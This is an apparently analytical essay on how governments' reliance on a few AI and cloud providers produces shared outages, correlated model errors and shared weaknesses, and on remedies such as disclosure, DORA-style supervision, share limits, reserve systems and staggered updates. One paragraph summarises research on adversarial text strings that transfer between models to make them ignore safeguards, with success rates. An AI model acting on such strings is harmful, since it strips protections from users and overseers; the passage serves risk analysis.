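Few public bodies can build their own decision systems, so many turn to the same private providers, as Creel and Hellman (2022) point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. The choice of language models is narrow. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of business spending on access to these models. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, and its estimate does not cover governments, but governments choose from much the same suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft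 and Google also held just over 60% of the global cloud infrastructure market in 2025, so an agency could change both its vendor and its model and still depend on the same data centres.

Price narrows the choice further. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, arranged for them to use ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency. Anthropic also offered its assistant for $1, Google charged 47 cents, and in September xAI offered 18 months for 42 cents. Testing the product and training staff cost far more than the licence, so an agency that has paid for both is unlikely to switch suppliers when the offer ends.

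Other governments have made arrangements with the same developers.

| Where | Developer | Date | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | OpenAI | February 2025 | ChatGPT for secondary schools |
| Britain | Anthropic, then OpenAI | February and July 2025 | Non-binding agreements to explore AI in public services |
| Greece | OpenAI | September 2025 | A trial of ChatGPT in secondary schools |
| Germany | OpenAI, with the software company SAP | September 2025 | A service for the public sector, planned for 2026 and based on Microsoft's cloud technology |
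| Japan | OpenAI | October 2025 | Models for officials, through the government's own assistant |
| Iceland | Anthropic | November 2025 | A trial of Claude for teachers |

The American deals were also joint purchases, in which one negotiator buys for many agencies. This gives small agencies bargaining power, but a single decision then determines what all of them use. The EU's proposed cloud act would let the European Commission buy AI systems for national authorities, and China already tells its counties to share models with higher levels of government.

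The table also offers weak evidence that governments copy early adopters. Greece followed Estonia within seven months, and in January 2026 OpenAI named both countries, along with Jordan, Kazakhstan and Slovakia, among the first members of a programme for national education systems. The evidence is weak because effective selling would produce the same pattern.

Officials can also converge without any government decision. A survey of 3,152 employees of Colombia's courts found that about a third had used AI, most often ChatGPT, according to Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

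Shared standards can favour one kind of product without naming it. In 2021 the White House budget office told federal agencies to install software that detects attacks on individual computers. CrowdStrike, whose software failed worldwide three years later, is one of the few companies that can supply it across a whole government. Common tests for AI could have a similar effect, though this is still mostly a prediction. If every state approved benefits software using the same test files, vendors would build whatever passed, and no state would check how the software handled a type of claim missing from the files.

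### Outages, shared mistakes and shared weaknesses

| Shared failure | What happens | How people find out |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service stops everywhere that depends on it | At once, because staff cannot work |
| Shared mistake | Every copy gets the same kind of case wrong | Perhaps never, because the results look normal |
| Shared weakness | One attack or hidden fault works against every copy | When an attacker uses it or a researcher finds it |

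On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update. The new file called for 21 pieces of data, but CrowdStrike's software supplied only 20 and crashed Windows when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike's faulty file affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but many of them ran essential services. Most family doctors' practices in England lost access to the system that holds appointments and patient records. The US Social Security Administration closed its local offices to the public for the day, and emergency call centres in several states had problems. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, although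 CrowdStrike disputed their method. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike's product. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was also an outage, but a government order caused it.

A shared weakness can stay hidden for longer. In 2020 Russian hackers planted a backdoor in an update to Orion, the network-management program of the US company SolarWinds. Around 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers broke into nine US federal agencies. Nobody noticed until about nine months after the first infected update.

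Language models from different companies can share weaknesses, so an attack designed for one model can work on others, though how often it works depends on the target. In 2023 Andy Zou and co-authors used open-weight models to develop strings of text that make a model ignore its safeguards, then tried the strings on commercial models. The strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of attempts but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only 2%.

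Errors are harder to notice when every agency makes the same ones. Suppose 50 benefits agencies use one model, and it tends to miss a rare neurological illness in medical reports. Payments go out on time and refusal rates are similar across the agencies, so nothing looks wrong. An official who asks a neighbouring agency to run a doubtful file through its system gets the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. If the neighbour used an unrelated system, the results would sometimes differ, and somebody might then read the file.

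*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) reports a test in which 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. If two models accept the same claim, an observer without an answer key cannot tell whether both are right or both are wrong. The observer can check by also asking about the opposite claim. In a disability case, the pair might be "the claimant can walk 50 metres" and "the claimant cannot walk 50 metres". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But if both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. With a correction for the models' habit of answering yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers.

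### How a better algorithm can lower overall quality

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even if nothing goes wrong with it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes two employers who each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both employers the same ranking, while the evaluators make independent mistakes. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

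Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that there is always some level of accuracy, higher than the humans', at which both employers rationally choose the algorithm but would together hire better people if both used humans. The proof holds under two conditions, which common models of ranking satisfy, and the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a human evaluator and the rival uses it. An employer then does better with its own evaluator, because if it hires second it gets a fresh opinion instead of the second name on the rival's list.
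2. Now improve the algorithm until the employer, still facing a rival that uses it, does equally well either way.
3. At that point, an employer with a human evaluator would do better if the rival also used one, because a less accurate rival is less likely to take the best candidate first.
4. Both employers would therefore be better off if both used humans. If the algorithm improves very slightly more, each employer strictly prefers it, and the overall result is still worse.

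The effect disappears if the algorithm is much better than the humans. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) also show, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that in a more general version of the model, employers acting in their own interest always achieve at least half of the best possible total, provided every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They find this result reassuring, but a public service that lost close to half its quality would be in serious trouble.

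The model fits only some public services, because it depends on competition for the same people. It could apply to public hospitals recruiting nurses or countries selecting skilled migrants, but not to disability benefits, since an award in one country takes nothing from claimants in another.

### When the same person fails everywhere

A more direct danger for people who depend on public services is that every system misjudges the same individuals. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected by chance. If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, 1% of people should be failed by both. If the actual share is 3%, the ratio is 3.

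They trained sets of models on credit records and US census data to predict things like whether someone had a job or health insurance. In some sets, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in others each model learned from different people drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but left the average error rate almost the same, so an examiner who checked only accuracy would have missed the effect.

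Testing each racial group separately would not have revealed much either. In the census data, the ratio for groups stayed close to 1, while the ratio for individuals was higher. The benefits agency could therefore pass the group tests described earlier and still share an error that repeatedly affects the same few people.

The results for models built on a common foundation were mixed. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models adapted from one large model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. In language tests, the extent of shared failure depended on how the large model was adapted. Two vendors that build on the same model may therefore fail different people. But *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found shared failures among systems in real use too, and improving individual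 models mostly did not remove them.

Creel and Hellman argue that a single arbitrary decision usually does not wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but rejected candidates can apply elsewhere. But if one algorithm with an equally senseless rule screens applicants for most employers, it shuts some people out of a large share of jobs without good reason. This can happen even if the algorithm treats protected groups equally by every standard measure.

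Their argument is about hiring and lending, where the law leaves the criteria largely to the decision-maker. Benefits law sets out who is entitled, so even a single wrongful refusal wrongs the claimant. Sharing a model makes the harm worse by spreading the error to other decisions. If the benefits agency, the housing office and the health service all use a model that misreads psychiatric reports, one person could lose an income, a place on the housing list and treatment. Across borders, people who deal with several governments, such as visa applicants, are the most exposed.

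Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be without work whether employers use one algorithm or 90, though sharing may change which ten. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this argument fails if everyone above a fixed score succeeds, because independent systems then give a candidate several chances to pass. Disability benefits usually work that way, since the law sets a standard instead of a number of places, so sharing a system could still exclude more people from them.

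### How often different models make the same mistake

A government might try to avoid these problems by buying from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that provides independent judgements, using two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Stanford's HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
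| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if they picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Random picking is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract independent people too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on how researchers define independence and on which models and questions they choose. However, when two systems wrongly refuse a claimant, the claimant is no better off if both erred because the file was difficult.

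Kim and colleagues had 20 models score CVs for job openings and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of candidates. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of candidates would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got no interview. Some of those candidates were surely unsuitable, so errors explain only part of the gap.

Later work found similar overlap on legal questions. Manrique and colleagues asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Administrative law, the field that matters most for public services, was one of the two fields where the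 models did worst, with an average accuracy of 71%. A few of the hardest questions were unfair, for example because they depended on a document the models had not seen.

Comparing models in pairs can understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs implied only 2.3%. Because there were so few problems, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to only about two independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items.

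Choosing models from different families gives only limited protection against shared errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family. But both models still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs, and with a second method of reading the models, the different-family pairs had the higher rate. The models' individual error rates affected how often both were wrong more than their families did. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. They suspect that developers use similar data and methods, and sometimes train models on one another's answers.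 Two ministries can therefore choose suppliers separately and still get much the same errors.

### Whether newer models agree more

More capable models seem to share a larger share of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that errors overlapped more between pairs of accurate models, even after accounting for developer and design. In the Colombian test, the four strongest models gave similar answers, although they came from four different companies.

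It is less clear whether each new generation of models is more uniform than the last. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name one example of something, such as a language, a dance or a colour. Among 58 models from six developers, later releases tended to give more predictable answers, but the trend was weak enough to be due to chance when small and flagship models were compared separately. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) also found an upward trend but calls it suggestive, because the newer models differed from the older ones in size and in whether their weights were public. Both papers measure agreement in general rather than agreement on errors.

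Even if overlap is rising, the number of shared errors may fall, because newer models make fewer errors. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 4% of claims, while the proportion of its errors that a rival model also makes rises from 40% to 60%. Shared errors then fall from 4% of claims to 2.4%. Fewer people are harmed, but when the model is wrong, a second model is less likely to reveal the error.

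### The case for sharing a system

The best argument for a shared system is that more people test it and one repair reaches everyone. Suppose a fault affects one claim in 10,000. The benefits agency handles 200,000 claims a year, so it would see about 20 such cases annually, probably too few for anyone to notice a pattern. Fifty agencies of the same size sharing the system would see 1,000, which would make the pattern easier to notice. If each agency had its own software with different rare faults, each might keep making its 20 mistakes a year indefinitely.

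Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when results come from one algorithm instead of many interacting ones. They also argue that a single system can combine several independent judgements. In their simulations of hiring, a shared system that averaged every employer's estimate chose better candidates than separate systems did, and both did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. They doubt that combining systems this way is always practical, because someone has to pay to build each component system. The gain would also be smaller for language models, because their errors are far from independent.

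They give more weight to the objection that a shared system may stop learning. If it always chooses what looks best on past evidence, it may never collect the evidence that would correct it. A fraud model that sends investigators only to people it has already flagged has this problem. Separate systems with separate records will sometimes flag different people, and in the simulations such systems were better at finding the best option.

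Developers can fix errors in a shared model very quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply rules with several layers of exceptions, as benefits rules often have. On one set of 74 cases, GPT-5.4's earlier errors had disappeared when the tests were repeated weeks later. On another set, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7% in March and 98.5% in April under the same model name. The developers probably updated the models without announcing it. If so, every customer benefited without doing anything. A bad update would reach them just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached its customers in 2024.

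The advantage of having many users also depends on them sharing what they find. An agency may keep quiet about its errors to avoid embarrassment, and a vendor may treat each complaint as a local problem. If 50 agencies each file away 20 strange refusals, each agency still knows about only its own 20.

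## Measuring and limiting the risk that many states fail together

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing shared failures needs a rough estimate of how likely they are. The calculation is simple, but nobody has good figures for it yet, so all the probabilities here are invented.

### Calculating the risk

Suppose ten states each have a 2% chance per year of a serious failure in their benefits system, such as a month without decisions. If the failures are independent, the chance that five particular states fail and the other five do not is 0.02⁵ × 0.98⁵. There are 252 ways to choose the five, so the chance that exactly five states fail in a given year is about 0.7 in a million. Including six or more failures barely changes this figure.

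Now suppose that half of each state's risk comes from one provider that all ten use. The provider has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops the system in every state, and each state has a separate 1% chance of failing alone. All ten then fail together about once in 100 years. The average number of failures per year falls only from 0.2 to 0.199, but a year in which at least half the states fail becomes more than 13,000 times as likely.

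| Arrangement | At least one state fails | At least five fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared provider | 18% | 0.00007% | Practically never |
| One provider for all ten | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Two providers with five states each | 11% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Four providers with 3, 3, 2 and 2 states | 13% | 0.05% | 0.000001% |

A shared provider also makes years without failures more common, because the failures come in clusters. The chance of ten years without a shared fault is 90%, so a decade of good service is weak evidence that sharing is safe.

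With two independent providers, each serving five of the ten states, shared faults strike both in the same year only once in 10,000 years. But a fault at either provider takes down five states, so shared failures happen about twice as often as with one provider. If losing ten states is exactly twice as bad as losing five, the two arrangements do the same harm on average. Losing ten is probably more than twice as bad, because when only five agencies fail, the other five can lend them staff and computers.

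The chance that all ten states fail together depends heavily on whether the two providers are independent, and models from different companies often make the same errors. If half of each provider's risk comes from a cause that affects both, such as a common cloud, that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) does a similar calculation for AI agents that can lose money. In its model, a single agent needs a reserve of $2,245 to cover its losses 99% of the time. With 256 independent agents, their losses average out and each needs $153. If all 256 use the same underlying model, each needs $782.

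### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Five vendors with 20% each score 5 × 20², or 2,000. But if four of those vendors use the same model and the fifth uses another, the score by model is 80² + 20², or 6,800. If both models run on one company's cloud, the score by cloud is 10,000. Regulators should therefore calculate the index separately for vendors, models and clouds.

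They also need to decide whether to count contracts or claimants. If five states each use a different model, the score by contract is 2,000. But if one of those states has 80% of the claimants and the others have 5% each, the score by claimant is 6,500.

Even a score calculated by model can be misleading. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (Belgaid, 2026) studies farms that each follow one model's advice, where errors common to many farms add up to extra damage. The score tracks this damage only if the models are equally accurate and their common errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, each pair of models adds to the score. For equally accurate models, the addition is twice the product of the two models' shares, multiplied by the correlation between their errors.

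With five models at 20% each and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the ten pairs add 4,000 (10 × 2 × 20 × 20 × 0.5) to the score, raising it from 2,000 to 6,000. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it below 5,000. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) also predicts that correlated risk remains as more AI systems join a market, although its simulations did not test markets of different sizes. It recommends auditing how errors correlate across all the systems in use, as well as testing each one.

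Ten benefits agencies could run such an audit by giving all their systems the same 1,000 medical reports, translated where necessary. They could not simply compare decisions, because their benefit rules differ. Suppose two systems each misread 40 reports. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same report in only 1.6 cases on average. If this happened in 20 cases, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.5.

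Some of those 20 reports may be illegible, which is a different problem from a fault that affects every agency at once. Belgaid warns that one test set cannot distinguish between these problems. To do so, the agencies would have to repeat the audit with reports from different regions and years.

### Disclosing the underlying model

None of these measurements is possible unless agencies know which models their vendors use. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) points out that companies building on the same few models acquire a shared dependency that no single company can see or remove. Governments whose vendors rely on the same few models have the same problem.

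An agency can require each vendor to name the model, its version and the cloud it runs on, and to report any change. This helps officials respond to outages, shared mistakes and shared weaknesses by letting them find out who else is exposed, though disclosure doesn't prevent failures by itself. It requires little beyond paperwork, but a public list would also show attackers which model to study to break into several governments at once. Agencies should therefore give the details to a regulator, which can publish each model's total share.

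### Supervising critical suppliers

The EU already supervises some shared suppliers to banks, insurers and other financial firms under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The first annual report under the act attributed a third of technology failures to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

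DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities used these registers to look for critical suppliers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services
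- how important the firms that rely on the supplier are
- how far firms depend on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

The criterion on subcontractors is particularly useful for AI because it can identify a model developer whose products financial firms use only through other vendors. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. They set no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

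Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The recommendations can cover how the supplier releases updates, or contract terms that create a single point of failure. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. The maximum total is about 0.5% of a year's turnover.

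The overseer cannot fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier only has to explain its reasons within 60 days, and the overseer can publish the refusal. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier's service. If many benefits agencies shared a model, a similar order would cause the outage that supervision is meant to prevent.

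Foreign suppliers are harder to supervise. A non-EU supplier must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical, but the overseer can inspect its premises abroad only if the supplier consents and the foreign government does not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU control over cloud providers could still be limited. There are also only about 30 supervisors, fewer than two per supplier, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

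A list of designated suppliers can also omit an important one. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, notes that technology outages occurred on the day the list came out, and that some suppliers not on the list arguably met the criteria.

Supervision like DORA's is best at reducing outages and security weaknesses. The overseer mainly examines security, continuity and recovery plans, so it would probably not discover that a model misreads psychiatric reports. A version for public services would need a new law and examiners who understand benefits as well as computers.

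### Share limits and required diversity

Limiting each provider's share reduces how many states a single outage, mistake or weakness can affect. With ten states of equal size, a 30% limit requires at least four providers and cuts the yearly chance of losing half the states from 1% to about 0.05%. But a looser limit of 50%, which allows two providers, raises that chance from 1% to 2%.

DORA sets no such limits. Its preamble argues that strict caps might hinder business and restrict freedom of contract. That argument is less convincing for public services, because the state is the customer and can decide what to buy. Hedden and Raghavan quote a stricter proposal, which would make it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. However, they think the case against shared algorithms is weaker than its supporters suppose.

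Required diversity has three main problems. One is that different models share errors. In Belgaid's central calculation, spreading farms across several models cut the modelled damage by 11% to 42%, depending on the crop. The reduction was only 1% to 16% when the correlation between the models' common errors was 0.5, and it disappeared when the correlation was 0.95.

Weaker models also harm people directly. Suppose that ten state agencies each decide 200,000 claims a year, and that the best model wrongly refuses 0.8% of claims and the next best 1.2%. Requiring five agencies to use the second model would cause 4,000 more wrongful refusals a year. The rule would make it less likely that all ten agencies fail at once, but would not reduce the average number of agency failures. With a single provider, all ten fail together once in 100 years, and over that time the rule would cause 400,000 more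 wrongful refusals. It would therefore be worthwhile only if one ten-agency failure were worse than two five-agency failures by more than the equivalent of those refusals. If the models' error rates differed by only 0.05 percentage points, the figure would be 50,000.

Belgaid gives a general version of this trade-off. When there are many users, moving some of them to a less accurate model helps only if

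λ > (r₂ − r₁) / (2ρr₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected errors of the better and worse models, ρ is the fraction of error shared by all users of a model, and λ is the weight given to harm from errors adding up across users. If the worse model's error is 50% larger and a quarter of the error is shared, λ must be above 1.

Even where diversity helped, the best division was usually unequal. Belgaid allowed average error to rise by at most 10%, and under that limit the most accurate model still served between 57% and 92% of farms. Dividing the farms equally among three models exceeded the limit for every crop. The values of λ and ρ are illustrative, and findings about fertiliser may not carry over to disability benefits, but the result suggests that regulators should be wary of giving every provider the same share.

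The cost also falls hardest on small states. If keeping a tested second model costs €73,000 a year, an agency with 200,000 claims pays about €0.37 per claim, while one with 5,000 pays almost €15.

These objections are strong enough to rule out forcing an agency to use a worse model for its everyday work. A group of states could instead require diversity in reserve systems, which decide few claims in ordinary years.

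### Reserve systems

A reserve system protects against outages and known weaknesses in the main system. It helps against unnoticed mistakes only if the agency also compares the two systems' answers during its regular exercises.

Fallback plans that are sensible for each agency alone can fail when many agencies need them at once. If ten agencies choose the same second provider, and it has spare capacity for three, the other seven have no reserve when the main provider fails. Regulators should also record the reserves, then recalculate the concentration index as if the largest provider had stopped. The European Central Bank similarly advises financial firms to map their AI and cloud dependencies and plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*.

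Small states can share the cost. Ten agencies with 5,000 claims each could split the €73,000 and pay about €1.46 per claim, as long as the provider reserved enough capacity to serve all ten at once.

### Staggered updates

A provider could send each update to one state first, to three more a week later, and to the remaining six a week after that. If each of the first two groups has an 80% chance of exposing a faulty update in time, 4% of faulty updates reach all ten states. After its failure in 2024, CrowdStrike promised to release its files in stages.

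Staggering updates across states works well against outages, which are obvious within minutes, but much less well against mistakes that are hard to notice. An agency might need three months of reviews to notice that wrongful refusals have doubled. If the provider waited that long between groups, the last six states would be using a model six months out of date.

Delay can also make security weaknesses worse, because attackers may study a repair to find the flaw and then attack everyone who has not installed it. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Security repairs therefore need a faster route, perhaps going to one state for an hour and then to everyone else. An hour would have been enough to catch a file that crashed computers as soon as they read it.

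Somebody still has to go first. States should take turns, and the state whose turn it is should have its reserve ready.

### Alerts between states

Alerts are most useful against shared mistakes and do little against outages, which every agency notices at once. Suppose each of ten agencies has a 20% chance per month of noticing a fault. There is an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one will notice it within a month. But without alerts, an average of eight agencies would still be using the faulty system at the end of the month. Alerts matter even more between states that rely on one another's approvals.

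An alert should name the model and version, describe the kind of file the system got wrong, and explain how the agency found the problem, without including any claimant's data. If the alert reveals a security weakness, only the provider and the affected agencies should receive it until the weakness is fixed. Agencies should test their own systems before suspending them, because if ten agencies all switched off their systems after one false alarm, they would cause a joint outage.

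Financial regulators have a legal model for this kind of cooperation. Arrangements with foreign authorities under DORA must include a way for those authorities to report promptly when a critical supplier breaks their rules. In January 2026 the EU authorities signed a memorandum with British regulators on overseeing critical suppliers.

### Supply guarantees

To prevent a government-ordered outage like the one in June 2026, an exporting state could give a supply guarantee, a promise not to cut off existing public services without, for example, 90 days' notice. Ninety days would be enough time to switch to a tested backup, but probably not to move everything to a new cloud.

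The exporting state would give up a fast way to stop a dangerous model, so it would want an exception for an imminent attack. That exception would have to be narrow, because the June order itself relied on national security grounds. The exporting state might also ask importing states to keep the model away from hostile users and accept security inspections.

A government could break its promise in a crisis. Oil importers reduced a similar risk by holding stocks. Members of the International Energy Agency must normally keep the equivalent of 90 days of net imports, and have agreed to share oil in a severe shortage. The nearest equivalent for AI is a locked copy of the model's weights, kept in the importing country, that the public agency using the model could run if the exporter cut off the hosted service. Developers would worry about theft, and the copy might need an export licence. A guarantee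 of continued service also does not fix errors or weaknesses in the model.

### What one state can do alone

A state can start most of these remedies through its own contracts, but it needs other governments to get the full benefit.

| Remedy | What one state can do | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require it in contracts and keep a national register | Combined registers, to calculate shares across states |
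| Supervision | Inspect suppliers on its own territory | Permission for inspections abroad |
| Share limits | Limit one provider's share among its own agencies | A treaty, or EU law, to limit shares across states |
| Staggered updates | Negotiate the right to delay and test updates | An agreed order, and a provider willing to follow it |
| Reserve systems | Buy and test its own | An agreement to share costs and spare capacity |
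| Alerts | Publish its own incidents | A memorandum on confidential warnings |
| Supply guarantees | Keep an open-weight model that no foreign order can switch off | A treaty with the exporting state |

Only cross-border share limits and supply guarantees clearly need binding commitments, because each can require a government to accept a disadvantage it would rather avoid. A state might want the most accurate model after its provider has reached the limit, or want to stop exports during an emergency. Several states could arrange disclosure and staggered updates much sooner by putting the same clauses in their contracts. This could especially help small states, since a large developer might refuse a request from one of them but accept it from ten.
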